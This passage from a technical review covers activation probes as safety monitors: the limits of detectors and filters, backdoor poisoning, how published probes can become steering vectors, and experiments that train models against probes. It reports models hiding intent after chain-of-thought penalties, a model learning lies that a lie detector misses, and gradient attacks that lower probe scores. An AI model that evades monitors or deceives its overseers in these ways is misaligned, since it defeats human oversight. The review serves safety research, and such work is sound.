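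Mahran's framework also limits what we can conclude when a monitor raises no alarm. A linear probe gives the same score to every activation on a flat surface perpendicular to its weight vector w. If activations have 4,000 entries, that surface has 3,999 dimensions, and it may contain both dangerous and harmless activations. Where it does, the probe's score can't prove that the dangerous kind is absent, even if nobody is attacking the probe. The work is a single-author preprint, but this point follows almost directly from its definitions.

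### Why detecting attacks is hard

Tramèr proves that, for small changes to an input, detecting an attack is nearly as hard as withstanding one, though people often assume detection is easier. If a detector is robust to changes of size ε, one can use it to build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 and needs no reject option.

The classifier runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the classifier's label is also correct.

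The search is too slow to produce a practical classifier, but Tramèr uses the result to check claims about detectors. Progress on robust classification has been slow despite much study, and limited data seems to hold it back more than limited computing power. A claim about a detector is therefore suspicious if it implies a classifier far better than existing ones.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector's reported accuracy was 75 per cent on small colour photographs against changes of size 2.9. This would imply a classifier with the same accuracy against changes half that size, where the best existing one reached 30 per cent. Such claims arose mainly because most teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapted to the detector. Other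 researchers later broke many of these detectors.

Provably robust detectors fit the theorem much better. The best provably robust classifier Tramèr cites had 39 per cent accuracy against changes of 4/255 of the brightness range, and the best such detector had 37 per cent against changes twice that size.

These results are relevant to probes because many of the detectors were readouts that applied standard statistical tests to a network's internal features. The results don't transfer exactly to language models, because the theorem needs a measure of distance and there is no agreed way to measure how far a harmful prompt is from its disguised version. The lesson about testing transfers more easily, because a high AUROC on ordinary harmful prompts shows little about how well a probe detects prompts designed to evade it.

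### Limits on filters outside the model

The alternative to reading activations is to check the text with a separate program. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on such filters. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open. If such puzzles exist, then for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The model has time to open a puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

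The theorem covers only filters much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make little sense, because one could use the filter's technology instead of the untrusted model, and someone would have to ensure that the filter itself was safe. They also prove limits for slower filters, but those proofs require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

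A further theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters that run for longer than the model, when the harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Reading activations may not solve this problem either, because researchers can't label training examples for a probe if they can't tell which ones are harmful.

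Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that lack access to a model's internals. A probe has an advantage here because it reads the results of computation the model has already done, so it needs very little computation of its own. If the model solves a puzzle that hides an instruction, the instruction may appear in its activations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this or show that any particular probe would find the instruction.

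Ball and colleagues admit that the models in these proofs are artificial. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency in which attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw that people had considered theoretical.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reassurance about backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, when an attacker plants them by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. If this training teaches the model to recognise those inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a recogniser too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

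Kaneko tested two kinds of secret trigger, one based on a learnable rule and one on a cryptographically hard rule, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the learnable rule, and both stayed at chance with the hard one. The result doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the randomness used in training. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part to get.

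White-box access helps a defender recover triggers, and some existing methods use gradients to do this. But it also helps an attacker rebuild an unpublished probe, because anyone with an open model and the probe's labelled examples can train the probe again. Keeping the probe's weights secret therefore offers little protection if its training data is published.

### How much reading the internals adds

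*The Oversight Gap* states a general ceiling on detection. The paper, *The Oversight Gap* (2026), considers a system that may leak one customer's data to another, and a monitor that sees only a single request and response. If P₀ is the distribution of harmless cases and P₁ that of harmful ones, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches and the share of harmless cases that it lets through. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of outcomes. If TV is 0.2, no monitor can exceed 60 per cent balanced accuracy. The inequality is not new, as the paper acknowledges.

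The best possible monitor that reads both activations and text performs at least as well as the best one that reads only text, because extra information can't make harmful and harmless cases harder to tell apart. An attacker lowers this limit on performance by making harmful cases resemble harmless ones, and a readout's gradient shows which changes make them look alike to that particular readout.

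The practical gain from activations may be modest. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compared ordinary activation monitors with monitors that never received the computation behind the behaviour. The second group learned from other runs of the same model that shared visible features of the original transcript. Across two tasks and up to four models, this group achieved most of the ordinary monitors' performance. Using the original activations improved performance slightly but consistently, and the improvement could be larger when rephrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

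The gradient objection also applies to external filters. Most are neural networks, so publishing one lets an attacker compute its gradient. This gradient may even be easier to use than an activation monitor's, because computing it doesn't require the weights of the model that the filter protects. Publishing a monitor therefore carries a risk, but the gradient objection doesn't show that the risk is greater for a monitor that reads activations than for one that reads text.

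### Rare triggers and probe accuracy

Activations are most useful when a model rarely misbehaves during testing. If 1 test input in 1,000 contains a trigger, an evaluator who sees only outputs needs 1,000 inputs on average to see one, and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) argues that white-box probing replaces this problem with that of the probe's accuracy.

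The relevant measure of accuracy is

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags and specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone. If a share p of inputs contains the trigger, the probe flags a share

q = γp + (1 − specificity).

An evaluator who knows the probe's accuracy can solve this for p. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, γ is 0.89. If the probe flags 1.89 per cent of inputs, then p = (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89, which is 1 per cent.

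Part of the improvement comes from the data, not the probe. Srivastava gives the white-box evaluator a sample of inputs from real use, where triggers may be common, while the passive evaluator, who sees only outputs, has test inputs, where triggers are rare. The preprint also gives a sample size for estimating the total risk, but its proof drops a factor of p, so the exact figure is unreliable. This error doesn't affect the formula for q.

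Srivastava also takes the probe's accuracy as given, but an attacker with the gradient can change it. Suppose they adjust the triggered inputs until the probe flags only 1 per cent of them, the same as its rate of false alarms. Then γ is zero, and the probe flags 1 per cent of all inputs however common the trigger becomes. An operator who still used the old accuracy figures would calculate p = (0.01 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0 and conclude that there were no triggers.

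## Experiments comparing the best direction for reading with the best for steering

The covariance conversion shows which vector someone can recover from a probe, but not how well the raw probe would steer without the conversion. Sadeghi and Becker measured how well raw probes steer in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was never the best steering vector, and for truthfulness it was usually far worse. But the gap varied a lot between settings, and the better steering vector comes from the same labelled examples as the probe.

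### Comparing directions at the same side effect

According to Sadeghi and Becker, most earlier comparisons tested whether a trained probe or the mean difference steered better. In several, the mean difference did better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, found that the two can detect a concept equally well but differ in how well they steer it. Comparing only these two vectors could not show whether a vector between them would steer better than either.

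Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a range of directions by varying λ, a setting in their formula. As λ grows, the direction changes from a noise-corrected probe to the mean difference. They tried 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance of an activation's entries, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another.

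The models were Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, in versions trained to follow instructions. For truthfulness, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions on about half of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

They measured steering by its effect on the model's probabilities. For truthfulness, the measure was how much the vector raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured how much probability shifted from words like "terrible" to words like "great".

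Adding more of a vector usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison between directions has to control for steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker did this by matching the side effects of steering. They measured the average KL divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared all the directions at the same small divergence, so that no direction would appear more effective simply because it disrupted the model more.

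### How far apart the two directions were

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was at or near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering instead worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

To allow for chance, the researchers grouped all the directions whose results were within one standard error of the best for each task, then compared the groups. The steering group was nearer the mean difference than the reading group was in all six combinations of model and concept. They repeated the test at ten layers of each model with a smaller set of directions, and the same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of those, the two groups didn't overlap. The one exception to the pattern was at an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference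 didn't steer truthfulness.

We can explain most of this by assuming, as an approximation, that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The probe-like directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of the push went in other directions. The researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along these directions for the same side effect, but that wasn't enough to compensate. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the approximation predicts that the direction at λ = τ will have 38 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and the measured figure was 21 per cent.

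Gemma's mean difference could barely detect truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63), but steering with it still changed the model's behaviour. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe to publish.

### When a probe steers nearly as well

The size of the gap depended heavily on the concept and the texts. The table gives steering effects from Sadeghi and Becker as a percentage of the mean difference's effect when both have the same side effects. The "best direction" is the one that steered best on one part of the test data, and its percentage was measured on another part.

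| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21 | 29 | 101 | 104 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25 | 19 | 110 | 108 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64 | 130 | 107 | 187 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76 | 22 | 131 | 103 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79 | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100 | 54 | 127 | 99 |

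With the original texts, the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the researchers used the steering prompts for both tasks, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. The probe-like direction at λ = τ also became much weaker. The matched texts were also shorter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the matching or the shorter length caused these changes.

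The result for truthfulness in Gemma was the opposite. With matched texts, the probe-like direction at λ = τ steered 30 per cent better than the mean difference, which is the standard method. This was mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by about two-thirds. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

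In these tests, probes ranged from a fifth as effective at steering as the mean difference to somewhat more effective. A developer deciding whether to publish a probe therefore can't assume that it will steer badly.

Sadeghi and Becker also studied a third concept, "unknown", using 4,000 trivia questions. They labelled each question by whether any of the model's six answers was correct, then steered the model towards "unknown" to make it say "I don't know" more often. Here they counted actual answers instead of changes in probability. On questions where the model had given inconsistent wrong answers, the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18. A random vector with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1.

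So the probe was nearly as good as the mean difference in two of the three models. Of the three concepts, "unknown" is the most like refusal, because it affects whether the model answers at all and because most of its examples were questions the model had already declined to answer. The experiment didn't test refusals of harmful requests, but it gives little reason to expect a refusal probe to be a poor steering vector.

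### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights only make sense in the model it was trained on, because another model has different activations, often of a different length. To transfer directions between models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between pairs of models using 12,800 neutral texts and no labels for the concept. They then compared each transferred direction with the target model's own.

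The twelve cases covered two concepts and all six ordered pairs of the three models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

The evidence for a real difference is weaker than it looks from the count of 11. Before running the tests, the researchers defined strong transfer as 80 per cent or more and weak transfer as less than 50 per cent. By those criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. Of the other three, one had strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for the steering vector, and two had strong transfer for both. The twelve cases also share the same three models, so they are far from independent.

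AUROC also understates how much the probes lose in transfer. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and its two classes follow normal distributions. If transfer reduces the distance between the classes by 30 per cent, the AUROC only falls to about 0.91, so the probe keeps 86 per cent of its above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the distances instead, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the original distance and beat the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases. Some of the loss in steering may also be due to the maps, which were much less accurate on the concept texts than on the neutral texts, so a better map might reduce it.

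For a published probe, it matters most who can fit the map. Suppose a laboratory publishes a probe for an open model, and a company wants to use it on a closed one. The company can run neutral texts through both models, fit the map and transfer the probe without collecting labelled examples. It would have to check that the probe still works, since these tests covered only three concepts and no deliberate attempts to evade detection. In this case, transfer helps the company defend against misuse but doesn't give its customers a way to steer the model, because they have only query access.

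Anyone with two open models can fit the map between them and use it for steering as well. Sadeghi and Becker carried the probe-like direction at λ = τ into other models and used it as a steering vector. It had 15 to 56 per cent of the effect of the target model's own mean difference for truthfulness, and 60 to 95 per cent for sentiment. Someone could therefore steer one model fairly well with a sentiment probe from another, but they would rarely need to. Anyone who can see the second model's activations can run labelled texts through it and compute that model's own mean difference, which usually works better.

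### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Other work suggests that reading and steering are more closely linked. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, a reading method that requires no training. This method applies the model's final output step to an activation from an intermediate layer to see which word comes out. Billa defines a concept's "linear accessibility" at that layer as the share of prompts for which this word is correct.

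The main test covered 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. Billa measured how accessible each concept was at its best layer and how much steering with the mean difference could raise the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation between these measures was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, where 1 means both rank the concepts identically. For example, the continent a place is in was highly accessible, and steering it in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the target answer's probability by up to 77 percentage points. Concepts involving odd and even numbers were mostly inaccessible, and steering them typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

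Part of this correlation comes from concepts that were neither accessible nor steerable. Excluding them reduced the correlation to about 0.5 in two of the models, but it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

The result doesn't show that good probes make good steering vectors. Billa also trained an ordinary probe on one of the models, and it was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering depended on whether the concept was lined up with the model's output, and a trained probe can be accurate without that. At the first layer, a model has barely begun to compute an answer, so the probe was probably relying on the words of the prompt.

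Although the logit lens doesn't supply the steering vector, it can still help someone choose which layer to steer. For four of five groups of concepts, the layer where the concepts were most accessible to the lens was the best layer for steering or close to it, but for geography that layer was almost useless. In a 32-layer model, finding a layer this way takes about a thirtieth of the computation needed to try every layer. Accessibility in a small model also predicted fairly well which concepts could be steered in a larger one.

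Neither the conversion objection nor the gradient objection covers this form of dual use, but it helps an attacker only a little, because anyone with white-box access can try every layer. Billa ran the main experiments in about four hours on a single graphics card.

### Using probe weights to steer

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a probe to provide weights for steering. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and they choose the size of the penalty by checking accuracy on separate examples. Across six models and six datasets, the probe's accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6 per cent, about 4 points higher than that of the mean difference used as a probe.

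In the main steering test, Gao and colleagues calculated how far to push each activation to reach a target score. If the probe's weights have length L, adding α units of the probe's direction raises the score by αL. To raise the score from g to g₀, they therefore need

α = (g₀ − g) / L.

The method succeeded every time it steered toward or away from one of four concepts. But success meant that the probe itself gave the concept a probability of at least 99.99 per cent when steering toward it, or at most 0.01 per cent when steering away. The formula almost guarantees this, whether or not the model's text changes. Even a push along a direction that later layers ignore would count as a success.

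In a smaller test that looked at the text, Gao and colleagues steered the sentiment of replies to 100 neutral prompts about films, three times each. They had another language model judge the replies without telling it which method had produced them. Among valid replies, RAPTOR controlled sentiment better than a method that represents a concept as a spread of directions, and the quality of the writing was similar. This is decent evidence that a probe's weights can steer sentiment, but it doesn't show that they steer as well as the mean difference, which the test didn't include. Sentiment is also the concept for which Sadeghi and Becker's best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, at least with their original texts.

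RAPTOR's directions were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a fifth of the labelled examples and retrained the probe, the cosine similarity between the resulting directions was typically about 0.9. Someone who has most of a probe's training data could therefore probably get nearly the same vector without seeing the published weights.

### A readable signal that gives no control

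A probe can also detect something accurately even when no known vector gives useful control over it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve a puzzle that involves combining some of six numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it starts by multiplying 6 by 75, it can no longer reach the target and has to go back.

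The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. The probes did better than chance early in a solution and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then tried to make the model solve more puzzles by steering it with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors they optimised directly to make correct answers more likely.

None of these vectors consistently improved the model's answers. In tests on 256 puzzles, one of the better results came from a mean difference, which corrected five answers and made four right answers wrong. An optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. In another test, probe weights corrected three and made seven wrong. Steering more often during a solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

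This is stronger evidence against conversion than a poor result from the probe alone, because even a vector built for steering failed. But the model is tiny and knows only one task, and correctness may be unusually hard to steer. A fixed vector can't easily make a model multiply the right two numbers, since the right pair differs from puzzle to puzzle. Getting a model to refuse a request is a simpler change. The results from Nwadike and colleagues therefore give some reassurance that publishing a probe for correct reasoning won't let people make a model more capable, but they are much weaker evidence about probes for refusal or honesty.

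### Checking whether the model uses what a probe reads

Some probes are accurate because they detect something correlated with the concept. If the deceptive examples used to train a probe mention secrets more often than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect talk of secrets. It would do well on similar test data, but it would miss a lie about something else and flag an honest conversation about passwords.

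Developers can check for this by ablating the probe's direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as it did when Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction. If a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.99 but removing its direction leaves the model just as deceptive, the probe may be reading a correlate of deception that the model doesn't use.

Removing a direction can make a concept seem less or more important to the model than it is. A model may store the same information along several directions, so that removing one changes little even though the concept matters. Removing a direction can also damage the model in general, so developers should compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction.

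If a safety probe passes the check, its weights point along a direction the model relies on, and removing that direction suppresses the behaviour. This is evidence that the probe is accurate, but it also makes the probe more dual-use, because anyone who downloads it can remove the same direction. A probe that fails is less useful for steering but may be easier to evade. Developers could run the check before publishing a probe to learn which risk they are taking.

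### What a determined user could still do

These experiments measure how well a probe works for steering. A poor result doesn't show that someone who wanted to steer the model would fail, because they wouldn't have to use the probe unchanged.

Pushing harder can make up for a direction's weaker steering effect, but it also increases the side effect. For small pushes, the steering effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, and the side effect grows roughly with its square. In LLaMA, the direction at λ = τ had 21 per cent of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness. Matching the mean difference would take about 4.8 times the strength and produce about 23 times the side effect. The side effect, measured as KL divergence, would rise from 0.0013 nats to about 0.03. On neutral text, this would shift at most about 12 per cent of the probability between possible next words, on average.

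The estimate is rough, because the proportions may not hold at that strength and the damage could be greater on other kinds of text. But it shows why the comparison at a fixed side effect matters more to a developer than to an attacker. A developer needs the model to keep working well for everyone, while an attacker may want only one answer and can tolerate some clumsy sentences.

The mean difference is an even easier way to get from a published probe to a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker computed every direction in their range from the same labelled examples, and the mean difference was the simplest to compute. A team that publishes a probe with its training data has in effect published the steering vector too. If the team releases only the probe's weights, a user with the model can still approximate the mean difference from unlabelled text.

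A probe's poor steering therefore protects against misuse only when the user can't get a better vector. A user who can add a vector to a model's activations can normally read those activations too, so they only need examples of the concept to compute a better one. For refusal, a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones are enough, and both are easy to find. Examples are harder to find for a concept like deliberate deception, where even researchers struggle to collect ones they can label with confidence.

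## Experiments that train a model against its own probe

A developer with a good deception probe may want to use it to make a model more honest as well as to detect its lies. The obvious way is to reward the model during training for lowering the probe's score. Training then follows the gradient to any change in the weights that lowers the score, so these experiments directly test whether following a probe's gradient defeats the probe. In one experiment from September 2026, training soon defeated fixed probes, but training against probes that the researchers kept refitting made models less harmful and more honest.

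### The case against training on probes

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. A developer who trains a model against its own probe can't tell from a falling training loss whether the model has stopped doing what the probe detects or has only stopped triggering the probe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), concludes that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on interpretability signals, because they need a tool that still works for detecting whether the model is misbehaving. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees for ordinary language models but defends one special design.

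Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which used a second language model to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The monitor could spot misbehaviour such as a plan to cheat on a coding test. When OpenAI penalised these "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because they read a model's internal activations rather than the text it writes.

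Training only on outputs isn't completely safe either. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, in which case training reinforces that reasoning. So Mowshowitz's rule reduces the pressure that training puts on a monitor but doesn't eliminate it.

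### Using probes as the only alignment signal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tests the rule on activations. The researchers used only probes to make models safer, with no examples of good refusals and no human preferences.

For harmfulness, they needed models that would comply with harmful requests. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had already ablated refusal. They trained the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. At each training step, the model wrote answers to 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe gave every token a score z, with a positive score meaning "harmful". The training loss was

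loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL.

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the base model's on ordinary, harmless conversations. This discourages the model from lowering its probe scores by losing its other abilities.

The researchers compared linear with non-linear probes, and single probes with sets of probes that raise a flag if any member does. They also compared frozen probes with continuously updated ones. To update a probe, they ran the same labelled answers through each new version of the model and trained the probe further on the resulting activations.

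They used 100 prompts from JailbreakBench to choose one checkpoint from each run. The checkpoint had to keep at least 95 per cent of the base model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They then tested it on a separate set of 40 harmful prompts from ClearHarm. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The last two columns add standard attacks. GCG automatically searches for prompt wording that produces a harmful answer, and prefilling supplies the answer's opening words. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a common method of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, here 750 pairs.

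| Model and training | Direct request | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no further training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
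| Llama without refusal, no further training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama, 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Llama, 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Updating the probe made far more difference than changing its shape or the number of probes. Updated probes also beat DPO in every comparison except GCG on Llama. More data helped DPO only on Mistral, where 5,000 pairs gave about as good a balance between safety and usefulness as training on probes. On Llama, DPO did worse on all three measures with 5,000 pairs than with 750.

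The exact scores are uncertain because the paper reports some of them inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper, the Llama model trained with an updated linear probe scores 0.35 on direct requests instead of 0.22, and the one trained with 16 updated probes scores 0.13 instead of 0.05. These discrepancies are too small to account for the gap between frozen and updated probes. However, the attacks were not adapted to this kind of training, so the low scores don't show that the models would resist an attacker who knew how they were trained.

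### Why updating the probe mattered

The models satisfied the frozen probes without becoming safe because the scores of harmful and benign answers fell together. Suppose harmful answers start at a score of 2 and benign ones at −2. If every score drops by 3, harmful answers reach −1 and benign ones −5. The loss is now zero, but the model still writes the same harmful answers and the gap between the two groups has not changed.

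Refitting the probe undoes this. The labelled answers have moved too, so the new probe again places its boundary halfway between the two groups. Harmful answers go back to a score of 2, and the loss returns. A general shift in the activations therefore helps the model only until the next refit. Writing a different answer still helps after a refit, because the activations then resemble those of a benign answer. In the experiment, the updated linear probe turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so by the end it could be reading a direction almost unrelated to the original one.

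If a developer keeps updating the probe and each new version detects the harmful answers again, the training might eventually push the model towards activations in which no probe can tell harmful answers from benign ones. That would be worse than defeating one probe, because the developer would have no working probe to replace it with.

The researchers checked for this by training new linear probes on the finished models and testing them on held-out answers. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two base models. Training against frozen probes had defeated the original probe, but a new one could still detect the signal. The one hint of damage was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers replaced the probe after every step with one trained from scratch.

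These figures are reassuring, but they came from labelled answers in a dataset, not from harmful answers that the trained models wrote. They show that the models still distinguished harmful text from benign text when reading it. A new probe might do worse on the few harmful answers that the training failed to prevent.

### Less harm, but few refusals

At the selected checkpoints, the trained models explicitly refused in at most 1 per cent of their responses to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, such as a program with a placeholder where the harmful part should be, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

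A large share of answers, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text, so Mistral's score of 0.01 partly reflects incoherent responses to harmful requests. This happened because the probe penalised activations typical of harmful answers, but the loss included no target for a good response to a harmful prompt.

Because the models didn't rely on refusal, ablating it had little effect on them. Ablation raised the harmfulness score of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. The symmetry between steering and ablation that Arditi and colleagues found for refusal did not hold for this form of safety. But this form of safety was fragile in another way. Further training on harmless conversations alone raised one model's score from 0.09 to 0.83, while standard Llama's barely changed.

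The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, against updated probes for dishonesty. They tested it on the MASK benchmark, in which a model is first asked what it believes and then pressured to say otherwise. In one test, a user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a secret congressional hearing, while the trained model pointed out that the premise was false.

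The share of honest answers rose from 47 per cent to 63 per cent with a single linear probe, to 70 per cent with 16 non-linear probes and to 75 per cent with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and general performance held up. But the researchers chose the best checkpoints using the same 100 MASK questions, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

After this training, new honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those in their training data. On MASK, their AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for a new probe on the original model. The training hadn't made dishonesty under pressure much harder to detect, because probes weren't very good at detecting it before the training either.

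### Letting the probe choose between answers

The Zurich and Tübingen team sent gradients through the probe into the model. A developer can also use a probe to rank answers and train the model on the ranked answers, so no gradient passes through the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both methods with Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training.

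In the ranking experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the training with pairs chosen by a classifier that read only the text. The share of toxic replies fell from 23 per cent to 14 per cent with one probe, 15 per cent with ten probes and 11 per cent with the text classifier.

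Training with the probe left the model easier to monitor than training with the text classifier, which doesn't use the model's internals. New probes had an AUROC of 0.93 after training with one probe and 0.99 after training with ten, but only 0.77 after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when the probe picks the pairs, the model needs to keep the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. But they trained each model only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so this surprising result needs repeating.

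In the other experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising it for high scores from a frozen probe. This would be useful to a developer who wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered dataset without picking up its tone. The penalty had little effect, as toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 per cent without it and to 35 per cent with it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained probes still had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97.

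### When training produces honesty and when it produces evasion

Unlike the experiments above, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) rewarded a model for misbehaving undetected. In its scenario, a company's cheap human labellers prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth. A lie detector, which is a linear probe on the model's activations, flags suspicious answers for more careful labellers to check. The model received a reward of 1 for telling the truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one.

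The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and a new dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a true and a false answer. The model was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which it tries several answers and learns which score best. It lied less when the detector used in training caught more lies. After training, 8 per cent of its answers were lies if the detector had caught 95 per cent of lies, compared with 93 per cent if the detector had caught 57 per cent.

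A simple calculation shows that the second model wasn't lying at random. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Lying earns more than the 1 for telling the truth only when t is below a third. At 57 per cent, a random lie earns about 0.3, so lying indiscriminately would have earned less than telling the truth. The model must have learned to produce lies that this detector missed far more often than usual.

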